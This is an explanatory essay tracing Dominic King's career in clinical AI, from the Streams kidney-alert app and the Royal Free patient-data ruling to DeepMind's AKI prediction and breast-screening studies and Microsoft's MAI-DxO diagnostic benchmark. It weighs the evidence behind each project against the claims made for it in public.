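# Dominic King on the safety, evaluation and regulation of clinical AI

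## Streams and patient data: King's DeepMind years, 2016 to 2018

Dominic King is a former surgeon in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) who has led health work at DeepMind, Google and now Microsoft. He works on clinical AI, software that uses machine learning to help diagnose, predict or treat illness. He began as an academic surgeon at Imperial College London, where he took a PhD in behavioural economics and co-wrote *Mindspace*, a Cabinet Office report on applying the field to public policy. He also co-founded Hark, a phone app for managing tasks among hospital staff. Digital Health reported in *Google's AI outfit focuses on health tech* that clinicians in a test at St Mary's Hospital responded 37% faster with the app than with pagers.

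DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, acquired Hark and hired King. He moved in early 2016, according to his Imperial College London page. Hark was sold in 2015, according to the King's Fund, a health think tank. But King told Doctorpreneurs (2018), a website for doctors who start companies, that he emailed DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in late 2015, so early 2016 seems more likely for the sale too. His team formally joined Google in September 2019. He later ran a clinical technologies group at UnitedHealth Group in the United States, and is now Vice President of Health at Microsoft AI, which developed the diagnostic system MAI-DxO.

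Developers usually test clinical AI first in retrospective evaluations, using records of past cases whose outcomes they already know. A prospective study runs the system on patients as they arrive, under a plan the researchers set beforehand. A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns patients or clinicians to use the system or not, which isolates its effect. Few systems reach this stage. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Harry Hemingway, a professor at University College London, described a pyramid with thousands of published algorithms at the base, far fewer that work in practice above them, and those that improve patients' health at the tip.

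Regulatory approval, by contrast, is permission to market software as a medical device. In Britain in 2018 that meant a CE mark, and many makers could still certify their own products. Hemingway called the mark "a small part of the piece", because patients want to know whether they will benefit. ICT&health's *UK hospital receives slap on wrist after sharing data with DeepMind* reports that Streams, the app King spent his DeepMind years working on, was on the UK regulator's register as a medical device. It was registered before anyone had published an evaluation of it.

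### How Streams worked, and why it used no AI

Acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function, causes few symptoms at first. Doctors detect it mainly through blood tests, especially by a rise in creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear quickly. NHS England had introduced a standard formula, the AKI algorithm, to identify patients whose results suggested the condition. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) pointed out that the formula needs an earlier creatinine reading for comparison.

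DeepMind built Streams to get the algorithm's results to clinicians. When the algorithm flagged a result, the app sent an alert, styled like a breaking-news notification, to a clinician's phone. At the Royal Free London NHS trust, DeepMind's first partner, a dedicated kidney team responded to these alerts. The nurse or doctor could use the same phone to see the patient's other results and history and to contact colleagues. Without the app, staff had to find a free computer, log in, check whether the results were back and then page a specialist.

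King gave early figures on Streams alerts at the AI Summit, which City AM covered in *How Google DeepMind's Streams app is laying the foundations*. Three months into the trial, the system was analysing more than 2,000 blood tests on an average day and finding 66 changes in kidney function. King said this was too many for specialists to manage, and that his team had worked with them to cut the number to 10 or 11. Clinicians opened 60% of these in under a minute. By those figures, specialists saw about one in six of the flagged changes. Deciding which alerts to hold back was therefore a clinical judgement, even with no AI involved.

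DeepMind (2017) announced in February 2017 that the first version of Streams was in use. King later told Doctorpreneurs that it had gone live in early 2016, but he appears to have meant 2017, because the hospital was still testing the app during 2016.

King (2017) wrote in *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* that one of the questions people asked him most often was why an AI company would make an app without AI. He acknowledged that the NHS formula tended to raise false alarms for patients with chronic kidney disease and made no allowance for a patient's age or time in hospital. In 2015 DeepMind had applied to the NHS Health Research Authority for ethical approval of a possible project at the Royal Free that would use de-personalised records to build something better from AI and classical statistics.

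According to King, the clinicians there changed the team's mind. They told DeepMind that their main difficulty was getting any algorithm to change patients' care. Staff shared too few computers and could be paged up to 25 times a day. King's research at Imperial had found that pagers slowed treatment for patients at risk, so a more sophisticated warning would have faced the same delays.

Another, simpler reason was that DeepMind's health team was small in 2015. Doing AI research alongside the app would have meant splitting the team in two, to keep identifiable data for Streams apart from de-identified data for research. DeepMind therefore never signed the further agreements that research would have required. King wrote that, as of November 2017, the company had done no AI development with the Royal Free. The statement mattered because by then DeepMind had spent a year and a half answering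 questions about why it held the hospital's records.

King was only postponing AI. "AI alerts would be pointless", he wrote, without a working app to deliver them. At the AI Summit he had said that once Streams was in place, a hospital could plug in a better algorithm from DeepMind, a university or a start-up. He also said there that useful tools had to be "practical as well as smart", a phrase he used again in the 2018 interview. The argument is sensible for a hospital that still relied on pagers and fax machines, but it assumes that delivery was the main bottleneck. The Independent Review Panel was less sure. It noted that detection and alerts were only one part of AKI care, and that fixing one delay could let other problems grow or go unnoticed.

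When King gave evidence to MPs on the Science and Technology Committee in January 2018, it was still unknown whether Streams helped patients. He said nurses had told DeepMind that it saved them up to two hours a day, but he called such reports anecdotes and said he would rather have been able to point to a paper in *The Lancet*. Researchers at University College London were running an evaluation, which he expected to be published by the middle of that year, but it came out later.

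King told the MPs that he would struggle to name one advanced AI system like those DeepMind was building that was in use at scale with robust clinical evidence behind it. He said it would probably take a couple of years of clinical studies to prove DeepMind's own research algorithms. He described the gold standard for a new treatment or diagnostic as usually an international randomised trial across several sites, and said researchers should publish their plans before starting so that nobody could hide a bad result. He wanted training data from many places and populations, because unrepresentative data would build in biases that harm patients.

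King supported strong regulation. In his view, an algorithm would be one input among many, and the clinician would stay "absolutely central" to diagnosis and treatment. He did not expect software to replace trained clinicians in the foreseeable future, and he thought no clinician would accept a diagnosis from a system they could not question. But he said DeepMind should still be liable if it failed to make sure that its algorithms worked, or to monitor them.

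### The transfer of 1.6 million records

The data dispute began before King arrived. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free signed an agreement with Google UK Limited for DeepMind to process about 1.6 million partial patient records, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. The Independent Review Panel found that the trust sent the records in October and November. The records identified patients, covered five years, and were for testing Streams. After *New Scientist* published a critical feature in April 2016, the two sides negotiated a fuller contract, which replaced the original that November.

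One legal question was who was responsible for the data. UK law distinguishes a data controller, which decides how personal data are used, from a data processor, which handles them on the controller's instructions. The Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind the processor, so most of the legal exposure fell on the hospital. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, confirmed these roles in a letter to the trust, which A&O Shearman quoted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*.

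The other question was whether the hospital had a lawful ground for sharing the records. It had relied on "implied consent for direct care", the assumption that patients expect the people treating them to see their notes. The National Data Guardian, Fiona Caldicott, who advises on the use of health information, explained in *Communication, expectations, innovation* that this ground could not cover developing or testing new technology, even if the technology was intended for later use in care.

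Denham's office, the ICO, ruled on 3 July 2017 that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. She said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their information, and that the trust should have been far more open with them. The law firm HSF Kramer wrote in *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) that the shortcomings broke at least four of the Act's eight principles. The ICO also judged that using 1.6 million patients' records was neither necessary nor proportionate. It imposed no fine but asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would meet its duty of confidence in future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an outside audit. The hospital could keep using Streams in the meantime.

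DeepMind replied the same day, and King co-signed the reply. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) accepted that the company had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its data rules, and people's fears about a large technology company working in health. They wrote that they had thought about what nurses and doctors wanted and had treated Streams as technology for clinicians, when patients, the public and the wider NHS should have been able to shape it and hold it to account. They added, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better."

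Suleyman and King also admitted that the 2015 agreement could have been much more detailed, that not publicising the work at the start was a mistake, and that DeepMind had done too little to tell patients and the public about the project or to invite them to challenge its priorities. Their apology for how the company had treated the public was unusually direct, but they did not concede that DeepMind had broken the law. They reported the ICO's doubts about the legal basis, described the findings as being about the Royal Free, and stressed that DeepMind had acted only as a processor and that nobody had raised concerns about the security of the data.

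The two men were generous to DeepMind when they wrote that the company had invited its independent reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". DeepMind announced the panel when it launched its health division in February 2016, about two months before the *New Scientist* feature.

King went a little further before MPs six months later. Pressed on whether the deal had involved failures, he said that DeepMind was a partner and would "take our share of blame". He named both problems, the use of patient data to test software and the failure to inform patients, and said that patients had a right to know how their data were processed. When asked about consent, though, he said that Streams was a direct care service, that hospitals do not ask patients to opt in to the software behind their scanners or laboratories, and that the decision had been the Royal Free's. That is a fair account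 of a hospital system in daily use, but it does not address the objection from Caldicott and the ICO, which concerned the testing before Streams went live.

An outside audit by the law firm Linklaters, published in June 2018, found the Royal Free's use of Streams lawful, with some improvements still to make. King (2018), in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*, said the audit covered the current arrangements between the trust and DeepMind, so its finding did not undo the 2017 ruling on the test data. In August the ICO (2018) asked Caldicott for her opinion of the auditors' approach to the duty of confidentiality, saying that her view might be "quite different". According to the Royal Free London, the ICO told the trust in July 2019 that it had no outstanding concerns.

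### What the independent reviewers found

DeepMind had given its reviewers unusual freedom. The nine original members were unpaid, signed no non-disclosure agreements and had £50,000 a year from the company to hire whatever experts they liked. Suleyman had chosen them himself, which the panel acknowledged was ad hoc.

The panel's first report came out the day after the ICO's ruling. Peter Wainman of Mills & Reeve, a lawyer the panel had commissioned, concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. He also thought it had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data, although there was no sign that anyone intended to. Security testers found eleven weaknesses, ten low-severity and one medium. The panel was more worried about public engagement, which it considered less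 coherent and visible than DeepMind's work with patients.

On clinical safety, the human factors consultancy Hu-Tech recommended a warning for lost signal, a clear order of responsibility for responding to alerts, and a way to manage high volumes of alerts, since clinicians who receive too many may start to ignore them. Another finding was that clinicians could not use the screen in surgical gloves. Hu-Tech also advised DeepMind to check whether its risk analysis had covered human error systematically.

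A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported progress on several of these points. DeepMind had developed a signal warning and replaced an ambiguous button, worded "will you see this person", with three clearer options. The reviewers now asked how well Streams would work in other hospitals, since an ordinary district hospital was unlikely to have a kidney response team like the Royal Free's. They wanted DeepMind to test the app with the least capable user in the worst conditions, such as a locum on a first night shift in A&E. They also warned that front-line staff might be too impressed by the app to notice its assumptions and risks. Early data on its benefits looked promising, but the panel declined to judge them until the formal evaluation was published.

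Governance had become the larger worry. The reviewers had seen no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts restricted what DeepMind could do. But they could not say how DeepMind Health meant to make money, and they doubted how long its voluntary promises would last. They questioned whether its parent company, Alphabet, or a new chief executive could order it to break them. DeepMind had said on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening research was going to use Google's cloud. The reviewers asked the company to explain what "connected" meant and to entrench its separation from Alphabet.

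### The move to Google

Five months after that report, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Suleyman, writing with King in *Scaling Streams with Google* (2018), called the move a major milestone and said they wanted Streams to become an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere. King would continue to lead the team from London, and NHS partners would keep control of patient data.

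Critics pointed to a 2016 promise by DeepMind's Suleyman that patient data would at no stage be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018) contrasted that promise with the new arrangement. The privacy group medConfidential also cited the promise, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. Julia Powles, a legal scholar at New York University and a long-standing critic of the Royal Free deal, called the move "trust demolition".

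King replied on Twitter that the public was right to be concerned, but that the data belonged to the hospitals and DeepMind processed them only on the hospitals' instructions. Computer Weekly reported in *DeepMind won't share patient data with Google 'at this stage'* that "at this stage" no contract had moved to Google and the data were still stored in the same place, and that neither would change without the partners' consent. DeepMind's official reply also relied on the hospitals' control of the data. Powles told Gizmodo, in *Privacy advocates raise alarm over Google's takeover*, that the company had said for two and a half years that it would never connect Streams data with Google, and that it had now reversed course.

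King was right about who had legal authority over the records, but Powles was raising a different objection, that an unconditional promise had become one that lasted only until a hospital agreed otherwise.

Digital Health reported in *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019) that five NHS trusts, including the Royal Free, had transferred their agreements to Google by September 2019. Yeovil District Hospital declined and ended its contract because it had decided it did not need Streams. Taunton and Somerset transferred its agreement even though it had stopped using the app after a pilot. In a post that Digital Health attributed to King, DeepMind (2019) said that its partners had had time to ask questions and choose, and that they remained in full control of patient data.

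King's assurance held on its own terms, because the hospitals were asked and one said no. Suleyman's promise is harder to reconcile with what followed. The Royal Free remained the data controller, but it planned to run Streams on Google's own cloud platform, partly so that it could extend the app to Barnet Hospital. Google later closed Streams.

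## What proof clinical AI needs: King's Google years

In 2019, as his team moved from DeepMind to Google, King co-authored results from two kidney projects and an article on what such results can and cannot prove. The article is the fullest technical statement of his views on evidence, although he wrote it with four colleagues. A study of breast screening followed in January 2020. By the article's standard, all three projects had produced promising results, but none had yet shown that patients did better.

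### The standard King signed

In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (2019), Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues asked why few algorithms were in clinical use although many studies had reported impressive results. All five authors, including Suleyman, worked at Google Health or DeepMind. King is listed last, a position medical journals usually give to the senior author.

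Kelly and colleagues began with retrospective evaluations, which made up the vast majority of studies. They expected a system to perform worse on patients whose data differed from its training data, and they thought only prospective studies would begin to show how useful it was. They called peer-reviewed randomised trials the gold standard but could list only a handful. In one, an algorithm for childhood cataracts that had looked promising in a small prospective study was less accurate than senior doctors. In another, automated readings of babies' heart rates during labour did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. Kelly and colleagues took that result as a warning that a more accurate system does not necessarily help patients.

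They wrote that trials "may not always be appropriate or feasible", but they did not explain when weaker evidence would be enough. That is a large gap in a standard written by people who were developing products.

They also objected to how researchers measure success. Most papers report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Many clinicians find this figure hard to interpret, and they can't work out from it how many false alarms to expect. Kelly and colleagues wanted papers to report a model's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) at the threshold doctors would use. They also wanted the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. But even together, these measures don't show whether using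 the model improves patients' care, which they thought mattered most to patients.

A model can also score well for the wrong reasons. One skin cancer algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Another system had learned to associate portable X-ray machines with pneumonia. Shortcuts like these may stop working in a hospital with different equipment or habits. Patients and clinical practice also change over time, and introducing an algorithm can change practice too, so the model no longer fits the data it receives.

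To show how much performance can vary between hospitals, the article cites a chest X-ray system that researchers tested on five independent sets of images without changing its threshold. Its specificity ranged from 0.566 to 1.000, meaning it wrongly flagged 43% of normal X-rays in the worst case and none in the best. Yet a review of 516 studies of AI in medical imaging had found that only 6% tested the algorithm on data from outside the institution that supplied the training data. Kelly and colleagues suggested that each healthcare provider build its own test set from ordinary local patients and withhold it from developers, so that competing products could be compared on the same data. For complex tasks based on health records, they expected that developers would have to retrain a model at each site.

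They treated bias as part of the same problem. They wanted developers to measure performance separately by age, ethnicity, sex, social background and location, and to validate each system on people like those it would serve. Algorithms trained mostly on photographs of fair skin did worse on darker skin, and patients with darker skin already tended to have more advanced disease when diagnosed.

Kelly and colleagues wanted regulation to protect patients from dangerous products without depriving them of useful ones. Software that keeps learning is hard to regulate because the version in use may not be the one that was tested. They preferred periodic updates, each after a full evaluation, to continuous changes that might let performance drift. They also wanted monitoring to continue after a product reached the market.

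Even a good, well-regulated model has to work with people. After US regulators approved computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms in the late 1990s, clinics recalled more women for further tests without improving outcomes.

Later evidence has mostly supported this caution. In *Crossing the chasm from model performance to clinical impact*, Marwaha and Kvedar (2022) discussed a review of 65 randomised trials of AI in clinical care. In nearly 40% of them, AI prediction tools brought no clinical benefit over standard care.

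### Streams: fewer missed cases, no change in recovery

The evaluation of Streams that King had promised MPs appeared in July 2019. Researchers at University College London led it, but King and several DeepMind colleagues were co-authors. Three other co-authors, Geraint Rees, Hugh Montgomery and Chris Laing, declared in DeepMind's AKI prediction paper that they were paid contractors of the company. The evaluation was therefore not fully independent, although an independent committee reviewed the analyses.

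The design was better than a simple before-and-after comparison. *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2017) set out the plan while the app was being introduced, so the researchers could not quietly change their primary outcome later. They compared the Royal Free, before and after Streams, with Barnet General, a hospital in the same trust that did not have the app. The main test period lasted 18 weeks, during which 47 specialist staff shared six iPhones. The primary outcome was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 120% of its usual level by discharge.

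Two studies found no clear improvement in recovery from acute kidney injury (AKI) after Streams was introduced. *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) covered patients who already had AKI when they arrived in the emergency department. The odds ratio for recovery after the app's introduction was 1.03, where 1 means no change, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.87. *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019) found a ratio of 1.00 for patients who developed AKI in hospital, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.71. Both intervals are wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit or real harm, so the results do not prove that Streams made no difference.

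Staff did recognise AKI more reliably. In the emergency department, they missed 33 of 266 cases (12.4%) before Streams and 8 of 242 (3.3%) afterwards. The median time they took to stop or adjust drugs that could damage the kidneys fell from 207.5 minutes to 145. However, the researchers collected these figures only at the Royal Free, so they could not compare them with figures from Barnet.

The cardiac arrest results show why that check mattered. Arrests fell sharply at the Royal Free, with an odds ratio of 0.55, but they also fell at Barnet, and the difference between the hospitals was not statistically significant. The Royal Free result alone would have made the app look highly effective.

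The best result for Streams was financial. The average cost of a Royal Free inpatient with AKI fell by £2,123 relative to the trend at Barnet (confidence interval £222 to £4,024), excluding the cost of the technology. Connell and colleagues estimated that the app would save money only if it cost less than about £1,600 per hospital stay, and they could not identify what had produced the saving.

King's public account was much more positive. *Using AI to give doctors a 48-hour head start on life-threatening illness* (Suleyman and King, 2019), published on the same day as the emergency department results, said that Streams had saved clinicians' time, improved care and reduced missed cases. It gave the 17% fall in costs without mentioning that this excluded the cost of the app. It did not report that recovery was unchanged, and it discussed what it would take to improve patient outcomes "even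 further", which implied that they had already improved.

Suleyman and King also wrote that specialists now reviewed urgent cases within 15 minutes, and that this might previously have taken several hours. The median review times for all alerts were 11.5 minutes in the emergency department and 14 minutes elsewhere, but about a quarter of alerts went unreviewed for roughly an hour or more. The researchers had no comparable figures from before the app. The post's claim about time saved again relied on the clinicians' estimates that King had called anecdotes in front of MPs.

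None of this had prevented approval, because Streams had been a Class I device, the lowest-risk category, since August 2016. According to the MHRA's *Freedom of Information request about the Streams app (FOI-21-471)* (2021), such devices do not need a clinical investigation to carry a CE mark.

### Predicting kidney injury two days ahead

Connell and colleagues offered one explanation for the disappointing outcomes. Creatinine rises hours or even days after the kidneys are harmed, so an alert based on it may come too late however quickly a doctor reads it. This explanation made DeepMind's next project look more attractive, because a system that predicted AKI could give the doctor time to prevent it.

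King described the unpublished research to a London audience as "the most mind-blowing piece of work I've ever been involved in", according to Digital Health's *DeepMind health lead says AI could soon be used in predictive medicine* (2019).

In *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*, Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues (2019) trained and tested a neural network on the de-identified records of 703,782 adults from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. King was a co-author and contributed clinical expertise. The researchers divided each patient's history into six-hour blocks, and the model repeatedly estimated whether acute kidney injury (AKI) would develop within the next 48 hours. It also gave its confidence, the factors most relevant to each prediction and forecasts of several blood tests. It predicted 55.8% of all inpatient AKI episodes and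 90.2% of those that later required dialysis, with two false alerts for every true one.

If 100 patients in a hospital developed AKI, the model would warn staff about roughly 56 of them and miss 44. If each successful warning took one alert, staff would also receive about 112 false alerts, so two-thirds of the total of about 168 would be wrong.

Some of those errors would be less wasteful than others. In the study, 49% of false alerts concerned patients who did have AKI at some point during the same hospital stay, and many of the others concerned patients with known risk factors. In the imaginary hospital, about 57 alerts would be for patients who never develop AKI during their stay. If AKI were half as common among the patients and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the ratio would rise to about four false alerts for each true one.

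Streams also produced false alarms. During the test period at the Royal Free, 2,254 alerts led to 919 episodes that clinicians confirmed as AKI, although some of the difference may come from repeat alerts. But a doctor can check a Streams alert against the blood result, whereas a doctor who receives a prediction has to decide whether to order more tests or change a patient's drugs before there is any injury to see. In *DeepMind’s Latest A.I. Predicts Kidney Injuries 48 Hours in Advance*, Kahn (2019) reports DeepMind's researchers as saying that hospitals could reduce false alerts, but that warnings would then come later and more cases would be missed.

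The study was retrospective, so it could not show what doctors would do with the warnings or whether patients would benefit. Trials of simpler alerts gave some reason for doubt. The NHS's *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* summarises a randomised trial, in 6,030 patients in the United States, of alerts for AKI that had already begun. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those given usual care. An earlier warning might do better, but showing that would take a separate trial.

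The other serious limitation was that only about 6% of the records came from women, some 42,000 of 703,782 patients, and Kahn reported that the model did worse for them. Later work at the University of Michigan indicates that adding more women to the data would not necessarily solve the problem.

The University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* describes how researchers rebuilt aspects of DeepMind's model and tested it on VA patients and on Michigan's own, more evenly balanced population. The rebuilt model performed worse for women in both groups. Extending it with Michigan data improved its performance at Michigan and narrowed the gap between the sexes there, but widened the gap for VA patients. The difference remained even after the team matched female patients from the two health systems, and the researchers suspected that the VA treated men and women differently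 in ways that affected the records. They used decision trees where DeepMind had used a neural network, so this was not a direct test of the original. The results still support the warning from Kelly and colleagues that a model may need local retraining, and they also show that retraining for one hospital can make a model less fair at another.

In their July 2019 post, Suleyman and King called the work their team's "biggest healthcare research breakthrough to date". They highlighted the nine in ten dialysis cases but left out the overall figure of 55.8%, the false alerts and the shortage of women. They were more careful about timing, saying the technology could give doctors a head start "in the future" and the team intended to find safe ways to add predictive models to Streams. King told Kahn that DeepMind was in "several parallel discussions" with regulators, including the US Food and Drug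 Administration, about the approvals it would need to sell such a product.

### Breast screening and the argument over code

The third project had the clearest comparison with doctors. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020), which King also co-authored, tested a Google model on past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK and 3,097 in the United States. It compared the model's decisions with the radiologists' original decisions, using later biopsies and follow-up to establish who had cancer.

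The model cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points and false negatives by 9.4 compared with the original US readers. In the UK, where two people normally read each mammogram, the reductions against the first reader were smaller, at 1.2 and 2.7 points. The model was no worse than the second reader or the final joint decision, but it did not clearly beat them. In a separate test on 500 US cases, it outperformed all six participating radiologists. A simulation suggested that it could do 88% of the second reader's work in the UK without making results worse.

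These are strong retrospective results, and the radiologists in routine practice had the advantage of seeing patients' histories and earlier scans. But most of the images came from one manufacturer's machines, and the American ones came from a single medical centre. The study also could not show what would happen once radiologists saw the model's output, which is where older computer-aided systems had disappointed. Kelly and colleagues had also raised the concern that an algorithm reading mammograms might find more early, less severe disease, leading to extra treatment with little benefit.

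King was more restrained about the breast cancer findings. In Imperial College London's *Artificial intelligence could help to spot breast cancer*, he said they suggested the team was on its way to a tool that could help clinicians. He added that "further testing, clinical validation and regulatory approvals are required" before it could make a difference to patients. Google's *Using AI to improve breast cancer screening* also called for prospective studies.

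In October 2020 Benjamin Haibe-Kains, who studies computational genomics at the University of Toronto, and colleagues published a response in *Nature*. They said that nobody could reproduce the work without the code and fuller details of how Google had trained the model. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Haibe-Kains called the paper "a very exciting study that has nothing to do with science". He also said that he was complaining about a trend of several years, not only about Google.

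McKinney and colleagues replied in the same journal. They gave more detail on their methods but would not release the model, arguing that questions of liability for medical AI were unsettled and that unrestricted access could put patients and developers at risk. They also argued that medical innovation must remain commercially sustainable. Three of King's co-authors on *Key challenges*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and Corrado, signed the reply, but King did not.

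Liability is a reasonable argument against letting any clinic download and use the model, but a weaker one for keeping training code from other researchers. DeepMind had also withheld the code for its AKI predictor, saying it depended on proprietary software, and had offered a written description to anyone who wanted to replicate the work. Outsiders can use a written description to build something similar, as the Michigan team did, but not to test the system a company hopes to sell.

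Google licensed its breast-screening system to the imaging company iCAD in 2022, and the two companies agreed a 20-year commercial partnership in 2023. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes them as still seeking regulatory approval to use the system as an independent second reader.

The strongest trial evidence came from a different product. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to screening in which an AI system called Transpara helped to decide whether a mammogram needed one reader or two. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported on the first 80,033 women in *The Lancet Oncology*. With AI, radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Because some of the extra cancers might have been harmless, the trial also compared how many cancers were diagnosed between screenings.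 Results for more than 100,000 women, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed that these cancers were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. This is much closer to the proof that Kelly and colleagues had asked for, although it is not direct evidence about Google's model.

### The end of Streams

Streams never became the AI assistant that King had planned. In August 2021 Google confirmed that it was closing the app. According to Olsen, in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*, all the NHS trusts that had used it had reportedly stopped already, except the Royal Free, which was to keep it for the near future. The news came days after reports that Google was breaking up its health division, but the company said the decision to withdraw Streams predated that reorganisation.

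The closure removed the route by which Suleyman and King had hoped to bring AKI predictions to doctors. Google does not appear to have announced any trial of the predictor on hospital patients, or any use of it in their care. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, published in 2026, cites a recent multinational study which found that most models for predicting AKI had still not been tested under realistic hospital conditions.

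## MAI-DxO: from published case records to a hospital study, 2025 to 2026

At the end of 2024, Microsoft AI, the division Suleyman now runs, launched a consumer health effort. The kidney and breast cancer models from King's Google years each looked for one condition in data hospitals had already collected. His new team built a system that starts with a few sentences about a patient, chooses what to ask and which tests to order, and then names a diagnosis.

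*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) used to test it. King is fourteenth of the preprint's 15 authors. *Science* published an expanded study on 22 October 2026, and King spoke to reporters about it as head of the team developing the technology. Both studies are simulations based on past cases.

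### How SDBench and MAI-DxO work

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on the US medical licensing exam, but its multiple-choice questions supply all the relevant facts at once. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," King said in a Reuters report published in The Express Tribune as *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

SDBench gives a doctor or an AI system two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or system can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues built the benchmark from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

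A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file, including the answer, and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result without marking it as invented. Nori and colleagues had first tried the reply "Not Available", but found that players could tell from it that they were on the wrong track. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

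A second model, the Judge, scores the player's answer from one to five against the published diagnosis. A score of four or five counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same. When Microsoft's own doctors graded 112 of these answers, they disagreed with the Judge on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those. SDBench also estimates the cost of the investigation, at $300 a visit plus the price of each test at a large US health system.

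MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and procedures that make an existing language model act as a panel of five doctors. It is not a newly trained medical model, though Fortune (2025) described it as trained on the licensing exam. One doctor keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and revises it after each finding. Another chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. A third plays devil's advocate and looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth argues for cheaper tests and can veto expensive ones that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's reasoning for consistency. After each debate the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, gives its diagnosis.

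Nori and colleagues published the full transcript of one case, a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. They ran the case on 26 June 2025, the day the journal published it, so the model could not have learned the answer from the article. According to the opening summary, she had thickened soft tissue behind her abdominal organs, in the middle of her chest and around her heart and blood vessels.

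MAI-DxO began with five questions about the patient's symptoms, medicines and medical history. She had been getting more breathless for two months, slept propped on three pillows, and was very thirsty and passing a lot of urine. Five more questions covered her joints, eyes, work, habits and family. In the third round, MAI-DxO asked why she took desmopressin, one of her medicines. She took it for central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that causes thirst and heavy urination. MAI-DxO also asked about earlier scans, which had found thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

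The panel ordered tests only after these 15 questions. Its leading diagnosis at that point was IgG4-related disease, an immune condition that can thicken tissue in many organs. Its second was Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in the body, and its third was lymphoma. A cheap blood test for IgG4 was normal, although other blood tests showed inflammation. MAI-DxO moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top and ordered a biopsy from around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All three results fitted that diagnosis. After a built-in prompt to check whether it was sure, MAI-DxO repeated the diagnosis, which was correct.

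The mutation result came from the woman's real records, but the Gatekeeper generated the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy findings and the X-rays, and it had access to the correct diagnosis. Such results probably fit the disease more neatly than a hospital's would. Doctors in the study used the same Gatekeeper, so comparing their score with MAI-DxO's may still be fair, but both scores could overstate performance with real patients. King's complaint about neat summaries also partly applies to SDBench, since every case starts with one.

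### The 2025 result and the conditions attached to it

With OpenAI's o3 model and several panels run in parallel, MAI-DxO solved 85.5% of the 304 cases. The 21 British and American doctors in the study, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, had a median of 12 years' experience. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, spent about 12 minutes on each and solved an average of 19.9%. The difference in cases probably didn't give MAI-DxO an advantage, because AI systems tended to do slightly better on those 56 than on the full set.

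The working conditions matter more, because Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other outside source. This stopped them from finding the published answers, but it also took away tools they would normally use.

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a post published alongside the preprint, King and Nori (2025) led with the claim that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. They also said it reached the correct diagnosis more cost-effectively. One setting of the system supports both claims. It solved 79.9% of cases, about four times the doctors' rate, at about $2,400 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. But the post opened with the 85% figure, and the version that reached it cost $7,184 per case.

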